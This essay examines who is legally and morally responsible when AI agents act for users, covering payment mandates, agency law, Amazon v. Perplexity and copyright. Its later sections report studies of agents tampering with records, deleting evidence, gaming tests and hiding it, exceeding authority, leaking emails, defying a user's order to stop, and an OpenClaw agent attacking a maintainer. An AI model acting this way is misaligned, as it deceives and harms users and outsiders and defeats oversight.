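In September 2026, six banks called for AI shopping transactions to carry an auditable record of what the customer had asked the agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). Two months later, a conference panel discussed the same problem, which is that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

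AP2 would give banks only part of this record. The payment mandate may reach the bank that issued the card, but the details of the purchase are in the checkout mandate, which goes to the seller. For Wednesday's booking, the bank might see a $4,800 payment to a permitted travel company, within a $5,000 limit, but it would not see the number of beds or the dates.

This separation is meant to keep purchase details from companies that don't need them to process a payment. Mobile ID World's *Mastercard and Google Put Passkeys at the Heart of AI Payments* describes the same feature in Verifiable Intent, where no participant sees the full record. But banks investigating a complaint need some of the information that these systems normally keep apart.

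The shared hash would let a bank match the payment mandate to the right checkout mandate. AP2 suggests that an automated way to request the checkout mandate would be very useful, but the current version doesn't include one. A bank that obtained both mandates could see that the family had agreed to spend up to 5,000 dollars with one of three companies, but it would need the original request to learn that the family had asked for a holiday by the sea.

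## Whose act it is in law

Whether the double room by the container port is legally the family's purchase depends on attribution, which means treating an act that software carries out as the act of a particular person or company. A complete record of what the family asked for would not settle the question. Courts have long had rules for people who act through other people, but those rules only partly fit software.

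### How a human agent binds someone else

Suppose the parent had given the job to a human assistant, Sam. The law of agency decides when Sam's dealings with a travel company bind the parent, who is the principal. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* explains the American rules using the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of case law by the American Law Institute. An agency relationship needs two people, a principal and an agent, who both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control.

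Sam has actual authority to make a booking if Sam reasonably believes, from what the parent has said or done, that the parent wants it. This test covers unstated limits. The parent never ruled out a double room beside a port, but an assistant who knew four people were travelling could hardly think the parent wanted one. Sam would therefore have no actual authority to book it, even though the same booking met every condition in the AP2 mandate.

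Sam can still bind the parent through apparent authority, which exists if the travel company reasonably believes that Sam has authority and that belief comes from something the parent said or did. In a 1917 case, Thomas Edison's recording company sent an agent to hire singers for recitals that compared live voices with records. The company had told the agent to make the singers' pay depend on each recital's revenue, but the agent promised them unconditional fees, as was normal in the business. The singers did not know about the restriction, and the court held the company to the promise. Similarly, if the parent tells a travel company that Sam handles the family's bookings, the parent may be bound to a 5,400-dollar package despite having set Sam a private limit of 5,000 dollars.

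The seller needs a good reason to believe the buyer has authority, however. DeMott describes a 2006 case in which a man ordered scrap railway cars using an email address at a company called Recovery Express, and his cheque for about 115,000 dollars bounced. The seller sued Recovery Express, which had given him the address but didn't employ him. The court rejected the claim because an email address shows some connection with a company, but not authority to buy railway cars for it. The court reasoned that otherwise even a night watchman with a company email address could commit the company to the same contracts as its president.

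If Sam has neither kind of authority, the booking doesn't bind the parent unless the parent ratifies it by accepting it afterwards. A parent who keeps a 5,400-dollar package after learning the facts must generally accept the whole deal, including the price. If the parent refuses, the travel company can usually claim against Sam, who acted as if authorized. If the parent has to pay because Sam had apparent authority, the parent can usually claim against Sam for ignoring the limit.

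### Why a program is not a legal agent

Under the Restatement, only a person can be a principal or an agent. "Person" includes companies and governments, because they can hold rights and owe duties. An agent needs little legal capacity, so even a child can sometimes make a contract for an adult that the child couldn't make on their own behalf. A program can't be a principal or an agent because it has no legal rights or duties of its own.

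DeMott compares a program to a typewriter or a fax machine, an instrument of whoever uses it. An employer can sometimes avoid liability for what an employee does on business of their own, but DeMott argues that the user of a malfunctioning program has no such defense. The user is in the same position as someone whose fax machine sends the wrong order.

Treating software as a tool also removes a safeguard for users who lose mental capacity. At common law, a human agent's authority ended automatically when the principal lost capacity, though American states now let people sign a document that keeps it in force. A tool holds no legal authority, so this rule would not stop a program from continuing to pay instalments after the parent loses capacity.

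An article in Communications of the ACM proposes treating sufficiently sophisticated programs as legal agents to protect their users and the people who deal with the programs. A user could then argue that a program had exceeded its authority, and a seller could reply that the user had made it look authorized. But neither could recover money from the program as they could from Sam. Kolt (2026) instead uses agency law to identify problems such as discretion, disloyalty and information the user lacks. He doubts that the usual remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, will work well on software that acts very fast and makes decisions people can't interpret.

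### Contracts made by software

Statutes have settled that software can make a contract for its user. The main American example is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under the Act, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. The Act treats these agents as tools despite their name, and according to the official commentary, the intention needed for a contract comes from programming and using the machine.

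Its rule on errors covers only mistakes that an individual makes when dealing with someone else's software. Suppose the parent uses a hotel's automated website without an agent, types 40 nights instead of four, and gets no chance to correct the mistake. The parent can cancel by promptly telling the hotel, taking reasonable steps to return anything received, and not benefiting from the booking. The hotel can't remove this right by contract. But if the parent's own agent books 40 nights, the parent has to rely on the contract and the general law of mistake, which helps most when the hotel had reason to notice the error.

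UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 and has published it with a guide for countries that want to enact it (UNCITRAL, 2025). Article 7 lets the parties agree how to attribute an automated system's actions. Without an agreement, it attributes each action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. A court might consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. Attribution doesn't fail just because the result was unexpected. The drafters also avoided calling a system's output a "decision" because the word might imply that the system has a will of its own.

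Attribution under this law only identifies the person behind an action. Other rules determine what that person owes. For example, article 7 would attribute the port booking to the parent but leave open any claim the parent had against the agent's provider.

An optional article 8 prevents the other party from relying on an agent's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. If the agent books 40 rooms for a family of four, the hotel should realise that something has gone wrong, but a booking for one double room may not alert it, because the parents could be travelling without their children.

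Article 8 might also protect users less as they learn more about agents. Once people know that agents often misread requests, a court may find that a user could reasonably have expected a misreading. UNCITRAL's guide partly addresses this by basing the test on what the user could have expected of the particular action, in all the circumstances.

The default rules for humans and software therefore differ. An unauthorized booking by Sam doesn't bind the parent unless an exception applies, such as apparent authority. Under the Model Law, a booking by the parent's software counts as the parent's unless the exception in article 8 applies. The Model Law leaves consumer protection to other laws. The European Law Institute adopted separate model rules for consumers' digital assistants in 2025 (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting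 in Business Transactions*).

### Amazon v. Perplexity

These statutes identify the parties to a contract, but a website's operator may object to the agent using the site at all. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered that situation in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (2026).

Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The browser on the user's computer loads Amazon's pages.

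Amazon told Perplexity before and after Comet's launch that its agents were not welcome. Perplexity chose not to have Comet send a signal that would have let Amazon detect when a user had activated the agent and block it. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. For the federal claim, Amazon had to show, among other things, that Perplexity had intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without authorization. Perplexity argued that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads, according to Atkins (2026), in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*.

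In March 2026 the district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the Assistant out of Amazon while the case continued. The judge, who had earlier indicated that it was a close call, found strong evidence that Perplexity accessed customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". On this view, the customer's permission wasn't enough. The appeals court paused the order later that month (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026), and a three-judge panel set it aside on 4 August.

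### The panel's reasoning and an earlier case

The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Facebook, Inc. v. Power Ventures, Inc.* (2016) supported the district court's view. Power Ventures ran a website that brought together people's contacts from several social networks. In a promotional campaign, it caused messages to go to its users' Facebook friends, with the users' consent. Facebook told the company to stop and blocked its internet address, but the campaign continued, and the court held Power liable.

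The court compared Power to someone borrowing a friend's jewellery from a bank's safe deposit box. As Seyfarth Shaw's *Facebook, Inc. v. Power Ventures, Inc* (2016) recounts, the bank may ban a borrower who arrives with a shotgun, and he then needs the bank's permission as well as his friend's.

In the Amazon case, the panel began with the wording of the federal law, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. "Whoever" covers people and companies. The Assistant is a tool, so it can't be the one that "accesses" Amazon under this law. Amazon had a good answer, because it was suing Perplexity, a company. It argued that the Assistant's autonomous actions were Perplexity's, since Perplexity's servers directed them and Perplexity had said the Assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper". Power Ventures had also used software, and that had not protected it. The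 wording therefore ruled out the Assistant but not Perplexity or the user.

The panel chose between them by looking at how the system worked. The Supreme Court has defined "access" as entering a computer system or part of one. Perplexity's servers received screenshots and sent instructions, but they never contacted Amazon's servers directly. The panel held that these activities alone did not amount to entry. Amazon objected that directing the Assistant was enough. This objection has some force, because someone who steers a robot into a building by remote control has arguably entered it.

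*Power Ventures* seems to support Amazon, since the court treated Power as having accessed Facebook. But the 2026 panel pointed out that the earlier court had assumed this without discussion and had mostly analysed authorization. The panel also found little help in a case that favoured Perplexity. That case involved a browser extension that passively collected data Facebook sent to its users, whereas the Assistant does more than collect data.

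The panel concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help, so it never had to decide whether Amazon's refusal outweighed the user's permission. The rule about the bank still stands, but it applies to whoever enters.

Amazon could reply with the amended *Power Ventures* opinion, listed as *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016). The Ninth Circuit held that a company whose permission has ended can't escape liability by enlisting a third party to help it gain access. Perhaps Perplexity had enlisted its customers in this way. But the comparison is weak because Power was promoting its own website, while a Comet user is doing their own shopping.

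The panel also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts interpret ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour. It worried that Amazon's approach could make ordinary customers guilty of helping Perplexity commit a crime. But treating the customer as the one who accesses Amazon also carries a risk, because Amazon might have a claim against a customer whose own permission it had explicitly withdrawn. Under *Power Ventures*, breaking a website's terms of use is not enough by itself for liability, but ignoring an explicit withdrawal of permission can be. In comments published in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks what the ruling means for Perplexity's users.

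The California claim failed for the same reason. California's law may define access more broadly, but it also applies only to a person who accesses a computer or causes the access, and the panel again identified the user as that person.

### How far the ruling goes

Because the case concerned a preliminary injunction, the panel decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. It sent the case back to the district court, where new evidence about Perplexity's control over the Assistant could change that conclusion. The panel said it was not creating a general legal regime for AI agents, and it did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, such as tort law. It also left Amazon free to regulate its customers' access through its terms of service.

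Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had applied the wrong standard of review and that such a ruling should not "occupy the field" where there is little case law, according to Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review Of Agentic AI Injunction* (2026). The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The refusal left the panel's decision in place but did not extend it to other kinds of agent.

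### If the agent ran on the provider's servers

Some agents use a browser on the provider's computers instead of the user's, as ChatGPT's agent mode did when Michael and Roesner tested it. The provider's machine contacts the website directly in these cases, so the panel's main reason for clearing Perplexity does not apply to them.

The location of the machine can't settle the matter alone. Someone who rents a remote computer and uses it to browse Amazon is still the person visiting Amazon, and few people would accuse the rental company of hacking. Who chooses the steps can't settle it either, since Perplexity's servers already chose the Assistant's steps and the panel still named the user. The difficult case combines the two:

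| | User chooses the steps | Provider's model chooses the steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Browser on the user's computer** | Ordinary browsing: the user accesses the site | Comet: the user accesses the site, on the evidence so far |
| **Browser on the provider's computer** | Rented remote computer: probably the user | Remote agent: undecided |

Earlier cases support different answers. In *Cablevision*, which Goldman mentions, a company recorded television programmes on its own equipment for its customers. The court held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button. By that reasoning, a person who tells a remote agent to buy a kettle is the one who visits the shop. But Goldman also cites *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), in which Ticketmaster beat a company whose software helped ticket brokers. He understands that the company relayed some of the brokers' requests through its own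 internet addresses, though he says the facts are still unclear.

A provider with a remote agent would be in a much weaker position than Perplexity. If a court found that the provider had accessed the website, it would have to consider whether that access was authorized, and a warning like Amazon's could count heavily against the provider under *Power Ventures*. The difference would seem odd to a customer, who might type the same request into either product and receive the same kettle.

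### The chatbot that spoke for the airline

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia attributed a chatbot's words to the company that deployed it. Jake Moffatt needed to travel after his grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy, on another page of its website, did not allow this, and the airline refused him the refund.

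Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the information its chatbot gave Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a page or a chatbot, and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning resembles DeMott's account of software as a tool.

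In *Moffatt*, the tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot, while in *Amazon v. Perplexity* the panel said the user was the one acting. The cases concerned different laws, but they are consistent if an act is attributed to whoever was using the software to do it. Air Canada used its chatbot to inform customers, and Comet's users use the Assistant to shop.

The same agent can therefore act for different people at different moments. Suppose a holiday agent wrongly tells the parent that a room is refundable and then books it. The booking is the parent's act towards the hotel. But the false statement came from the provider's product, so the parent could argue, as Moffatt did, that the provider is responsible for it. Whether that argument succeeded would depend partly on the provider's terms and the governing law.

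### A right to delegate

The Amazon ruling doesn't give users a right to use an agent on a website. Amazon can still forbid agents in its terms of service, and it may close the accounts of customers who use them. *Delegation Rights*, published in July 2026, proposes a legal right to delegate the use of an online account, which would limit such bans if the software met certain conditions.

Platforms have several reasons to object to agents, which can increase the load on the platforms' computers, make fraud harder to detect and expose other people's data. Agents also bypass advertising and product rankings, which matters to a shop's profits but is a weaker reason to restrict its customers. Amazon argued in court that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method and might create security risks. The panel found Amazon's evidence of these harms weak.

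The paper's economic argument is that giving one side complete control can discourage investment. Suppose a developer could spend 1 million dollars adapting an agent to a shop's website and earn 1.6 million from it. If the shop can block the agent at will, it can wait until the developer has spent the money and then demand half the earnings. That would leave the developer with 800,000 dollars, less than the cost, so a developer who foresees the demand won't invest. Economists call this problem "hold-up".

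Giving users complete control can also weaken the developer's reason to prevent harm to others. Suppose the agent causes 900,000 dollars of fraud and other losses for the shop and its other customers. The developer still makes a 600,000 dollar profit, but everyone together is 300,000 dollars worse off. Even if safeguards costing 200,000 dollars would cut those losses to 100,000, a developer that doesn't bear the losses has little reason to pay for the safeguards.

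*Delegation Rights* therefore proposes certification. A platform could not refuse a certified agent merely because it was automated, but could still exclude an agent that failed the standard. In the example, the developer would have to pay for the safeguards but would still earn 400,000 dollars, while others would lose 100,000, for an overall gain of 300,000 dollars. The paper's simulations also only illustrate its model, so they can't show how large the benefit would be in a real market.

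To qualify, an agent would have to stay within traffic limits, keep records for auditing, and not bypass security checks. Perplexity's decision not to reveal when the Assistant was active might make certification difficult, although *Delegation Rights* does not rule on that dispute.

The proposal's effects depend largely on who sets the standard. A platform that controlled certification could use security as a pretext to reject rivals, while a lenient certifier could expose platforms and other customers to unsafe agents. The case for a right to delegate is also stronger for some accounts than for others. An agent that buys a kettle mostly affects its user and the shop, but an agent in a social media account can read what friends write and message them, though they never agreed to deal with it. The platform therefore has a better reason to keep control in the second case.

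## Authorship and moral responsibility

When an AI agent books a hotel for a parent, the law can treat the booking as the parent's purchase even if the parent never decided on that hotel. Moral authorship requires that decision, but a parent who isn't the author of a booking may still be responsible for it.

### Actor and author

Hobbes, in *Leviathan*, published an account of acting through others in 1651. When one person represents another, Hobbes calls the one who performs the act the "actor" and the one who owns it the "author". An ambassador who signs a treaty is the actor, and the king who sent him is the author. Applied to AI agents, the distinction suggests a short argument:

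1. Whoever authorizes an act owns it.
2. The user authorized the agent.
3. So the user owns what the agent does.

Suppose an agent booking a family holiday finds that children under two fly for a tenth of the fare, and enters a four-year-old's age as one. The parent never thought of this and would have forbidden it. The parent did authorize the agent to fill in the airline's form, but it follows that the parent is responsible for the false age only if the parent authorized everything the agent entered, and the parent did not.

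In the same chapter, Hobbes wrote that people own everything their representative does only if they give authority "without stint". If they set limits, they own only what they commissioned. Almost everyone who delegates a task sets some limits, spoken or not, so on this view the parent doesn't own the lie.

That answer could excuse too much. If unspoken limits ruled out every act the user later disliked, users could take credit for an agent's successes without being responsible for any of its failures. A fairer test is what the parent would have accepted when handing over the task. Anyone booking a holiday accepts the risk of a hotel with thin walls, but not the risk that the agent will lie to an airline. The parent's later conduct also matters, because a parent who discovers the false age and keeps the discount becomes responsible for the lie.

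Sometimes a user chooses the aim of an act but not its details. When OpenClaw emailed a professor for the students in a study by Pochampally and colleagues, the message served the students' purpose, but they had not chosen its wording.

An agent can also follow one person's orders using another person's authority. In *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study of agents with real tools, people who didn't own the agents asked them to run commands and retrieve private emails. The agents complied with most of these requests and disclosed 124 email records. The people who made the requests decided on the disclosure, so they were its authors, although it depended on the owners' access.

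A person can be responsible without being an author. A dog's owner doesn't decide that it will bite the postman, but the postman can fairly hold the owner responsible for leaving the gate open. In a passage from chapter 27 that Pomona College reproduces, Hobbes says that an author can't accuse an actor of a crime the author authorized, but that both are criminals towards a third party it injures. If the actor is a program, the injured person can seek redress only from humans.

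### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that sometimes no human will be responsible either. He was writing about machines that learn, such as those built on neural networks. His argument has two premises:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they could control and foresee it.
2. Nobody can control or foresee the particular acts of a learning machine.
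3. So nobody is responsible for those acts.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close. Today's agents fit his description fairly well. A model usually stops learning before anyone uses it, but neither its developer nor its user can predict which hotel it will choose.

The usual reply to the first premise is that earlier control can be enough for responsibility. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car just before a crash, but could have decided not to drive. Similarly, a parent can't control every step an agent takes, but can decide whether to run it, which accounts to connect and when it must ask for permission.

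The second premise is true of particular acts, but people can often foresee the kind of thing that will go wrong. In the tests at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 per cent of cases. If that rate applied to a user's own tasks, and the failures were independent, the chance of at least one breach in ten tasks would be

$$1-0.808^{10}\approx 88\text{ per cent}.$$

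A user who knew this could hardly call the first breach unforeseeable. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), which concerns agents that search for weaknesses in computer systems, similarly suggests that responsibility for foreseeable acts stays with the user who delegates and can't pass entirely to the model's provider or the tool's maker.

Even if an agent's behaviour were completely unpredictable, its operator would know this and would still be choosing to release it. The operator may have a duty not to deploy an agent whose behaviour they cannot foresee. That duty has to depend on how much damage is possible and whether anyone could undo it, because a strict version would also forbid hiring a new employee. A parent can reasonably let an unpredictable agent collect hotel reviews, but not let it make a non-refundable payment of 4,800 dollars without checking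 it first.

These replies leave a smaller gap than the one Matthias described. Sometimes the developer and the user both take reasonable care, and the agent still does something neither had reason to expect. Perhaps nobody then deserves blame, as when a healthy tree falls on a car. Somebody can still have a duty to explain what happened and prevent it from happening again.

### Tracking and tracing

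In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for people to remain in control of a machine that nobody steers. "Tracking" requires the machine's behaviour to respond to people's relevant moral reasons and to the facts of the situation. "Tracing" requires at least one person involved in designing or using the machine to be able to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them accountable for its effects.

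A simple test of tracking is to change the reason and see whether the behaviour changes. If the agent would book the room beside the container port whether the family's child was four or 14, its choice doesn't respond to the child's safety.

Tracing responsibility to a person can fail even when the people involved have all the necessary knowledge between them. The parent knows about the child but not how often agents overlook such details, and the developer who knows that rate has never heard of the child. The developer could help by publishing the rate in terms the parent can understand, but a warning on page 40 of the terms of service would do little to inform the parent.

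Tracking and tracing are conditions for proper control, so they don't settle who deserves blame. Poor tracking suggests questioning the people who trained and configured the agent, and poor tracing suggests questioning whoever released it without having anyone in place who understood it.

### The nearest human

Matthias worried that nobody would be responsible. The opposite danger is that people blame the nearest human, even though that person had little control. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for this from Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the people inside, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at its operator's expense.

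One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots misread the situation and lost control. Public accounts focused on their errors, but automation had left pilots with little practice flying by hand at high altitude, and it returned control to them when the aircraft was hardest to fly.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users of coding agents remained responsible for evaluating code they had neither written nor closely followed, and that this became harder when the code went beyond what they knew. The study concludes that giving users final approval isn't enough to make this responsibility meaningful. Even a user who reads every line of a program may be unable to judge it.

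The blame a user deserves should depend on what they could understand and change. If an agent asks a parent to approve a script that only a programmer could assess, most of the blame for a bad result belongs to the company that designed the request. But users who choose not to know how an agent will get a result have a much weaker excuse.

### Vague instructions and dishonest gains

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested how people behave when they can let a machine choose the method. Participants watched ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, so an honest report always paid 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes paid 60.

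In the first study, some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

| Method | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Examples | Chose one of three sets of example reports to train the program | about 50% |
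| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, some participants again reported the rolls themselves, while the others could choose whether to delegate. About half of those given the choice delegated, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

The dial had seven settings, and only "maximize accuracy" counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have been honest 14 per cent of the time. But their choices don't look random. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half cheated to the fullest extent, which is well above chance.

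Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the moral cost of cheating, meaning the discomfort of seeing oneself, or being seen by others, as dishonest. Let $g$ be the gain from cheating, $m$ the moral cost of ordering it explicitly, and $\lambda$ the share of that cost that remains under a given way of instructing the machine. A person cheats when

$$g>\lambda m.$$

Suppose someone would give up 40 cents to avoid feeling like a liar. They won't write a rule that reports every die roll of one as a six, because they can gain at most 25 cents. If using a dial instead halves the discomfort to 20 cents, the same person will turn it towards profit.

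In this experiment, the dice fixed the honest payment, so the program could raise profits only by lying. A participant who chose "maximize profit" had effectively ordered it to cheat and had little excuse. Everyday goals are more ambiguous. An agent can find the cheapest fare honestly, so a parent who asks for it hasn't ordered the agent to lie about a child's age.

People who don't tell an agent to lie might still hope it will. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the agent to do what it thought was right, then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". Someone who writes this keeps the money if the hint works and can blame the agent if anyone finds out. The vagueness makes their part in the lie harder to prove, but if they expected and welcomed the lie, they share authorship of it.

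When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for at least some cheating. There was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more often than they asked people, although a second experiment, about declaring taxable income, found a small difference. How much people can leave unsaid in an instruction therefore seems to matter more than whether a machine receives it.

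Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to carry out the die-roll instructions and paid them more for complying. These people carried out 42 per cent of the fully dishonest instructions, while GPT-4 carried out 93 per cent. In the tax experiment, the figures were 26 per cent for people and 61 per cent for GPT-4. A human agent can refuse an author's order, and many did so even though it reduced their pay. GPT-4 provided much less of this check, although it and the other models tested were much more honest when the user's message ended with an explicit ban on misreporting.

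### Dishonest orders to newer models

Models newer than GPT-4 vary widely in whether they will help conceal a crime. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) told 16 models that they were monitoring staff messages at a fictional bank. An employee who had found evidence of fraud wrote that he was bleeding in the basement, and the chief executive then asked the agent to delete the employee's messages. Twelve models did so in at least half of their ten runs. The other four, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2, never did, and GPT-5.2 tried to get help every time. The prompt stressed obedience and profit, so these figures measure how models respond to pressure and do not estimate how often they would cover up a crime in an ordinary office.

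In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), the user is Marcus, a fictional founder who is closing his company and has paid himself 35,000 dollars that he doesn't want investors to notice. He never tells the agent to hide the payment, but he asks for a short, friendly reply to a suspicious investor and describes the line recording the payment as outdated. DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. The researchers had searched for failures and adjusted the scenario using particular models, so the figures don't reliably rank the models.

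Marcus is the author of the cover-up despite his mild wording, because he knew what each request was for. In a different run, GPT-5.5 worked out what he had done and passed information from his files to the lawyer handling the closure. Marcus told it to stop, but it later warned the investors while he was away. He was clearly not the author of that warning, even though he had given the agent access to his laptop. If the agent had been wrong about the fraud, he could fairly have demanded an explanation from its developer, OpenAI. Under OpenAI's rules, its models should refuse in such cases and not act as enforcers.

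Agents also cheat without any hint from the user. *CheatBench* (2026) measured this on tasks ranging from mathematics to chess, first with a prompt that did not mention honesty and then with one of two short reminders about it.

| Model | No reminder | "Do your own work" | "Don't cheat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 4% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 16% | 13% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37% | 22% | 17% |
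| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 80% | 59% |

A user who knows that a one-sentence instruction not to cheat would prevent most of the cheating, but doesn't include it, bears some responsibility when the agent cheats. But the same instruction barely reduced cheating by Gemini 3.8 Flash. If that model cheated after a user told it not to, the user would bear little responsibility and the developer would bear more.

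Users may never learn that they have benefited from a shortcut. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave agents coding tasks with a test that contradicted the requirements, so no honest solution could pass. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of 120 attempts by rewriting its solution to fit the test, and clearly explained the conflict in only 19 of them. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts and reported the contradiction in 238.

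Asking a model about its principles beforehand would have been a poor way to predict this, because GPT-5.6 Sol had rejected the dishonest shortcut in all 200 of the study's written dilemmas. An agent's record is better evidence, but people can misuse it. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues showed participants how different agents had reported earlier die rolls, then let them choose an agent. Participants preferred the dishonest agents, whether human or machine. Someone who chooses an agent for its dishonest record doesn't need to tell it to be dishonest.

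### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a minor speed improvement to matplotlib, a tool for drawing charts that people download about 130 million times a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the project requires a human who understands the change to be involved in any new code, as he explains in a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026). Willison reports that the agent replied with a link to a blog post in which it accused Shambaugh of prejudice. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* reports that the agent later published an apology.

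The agent's operator eventually came forward anonymously. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh writes that the operator described the agent as a social experiment. According to a copy of his post on Longterm Wiki, the operator ran it on an isolated machine with its own accounts and switched between several companies' models so that no single company could see everything it did. The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack and didn't explain why.

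The operator's share in authoring the attack depends partly on the instructions they gave the agent. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) objected that nobody could know the agent was autonomous without seeing its prompt. If the operator ordered the attack, they were its author. Jonas writes on a personal blog that the agent's personality file contained aggressive traits but no command to do harm. If this second-hand account is right, the operator probably never decided to attack Shambaugh.

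The operator would still bear considerable responsibility. They may not have foreseen this particular post, but maintainers often reject proposed code, and an agent with an aggressive character and its own public accounts could easily respond badly. Once the operator knew about the post, they also met both of Matthias's conditions for responsibility, because they could foresee further attacks and could switch the agent off. Spreading the work across several companies strengthens the case against the operator, because it left no one else able to understand what the agent was doing.

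Shambaugh's immediate difficulty was that he didn't know whom to ask, because the operator was anonymous. He would have had this problem even if the agent had been perfectly predictable. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes a wider version of it. Effects on outsiders were clearly visible in 30 of the items it examined, but the people affected rarely received notice or had any way to challenge what the agent did. The person who needs a remedy is often not the one who gave the agent permission. The agent's apology could not serve as a remedy, since it didn't commit any person to behave differently.

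### Who is the author of a prompted picture

Whether someone who directs a machine is an author is also a question in American copyright law, though there it concerns the work produced rather than the act. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler sought copyright in a picture that his AI system had made on its own. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in March 2025. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal, without giving reasons (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). A machine therefore can't be the author of a work, but whether the person who prompts it can be remains open.

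Jason Allen claims to be the author of *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which he made using more than 600 prompts in the image generator Midjourney. The picture won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. The Copyright Office asked him to exclude the parts that Midjourney had generated, according to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*. Allen refused, and the office denied registration. He sued in 2024. In January 2026 the office told the court that Allen was claiming authorship of expression that Midjourney had created, Moreno (2026) reports in *Copyright Office Tells Colo. Court Artist Can't Register AI Work*. The law firm McBrayer expected a ruling by the end of September, and the case was still pending in late May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026).

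Allen's position has some appeal. Film directors don't operate every camera, and someone who rejects hundreds of versions before accepting one has made many decisions about the result. The office, however, in effect treats Allen as a patron who sends a painter 600 comments. Such a patron influences the picture and can refuse it, but doesn't become the painter, because the painter still decides how it looks.

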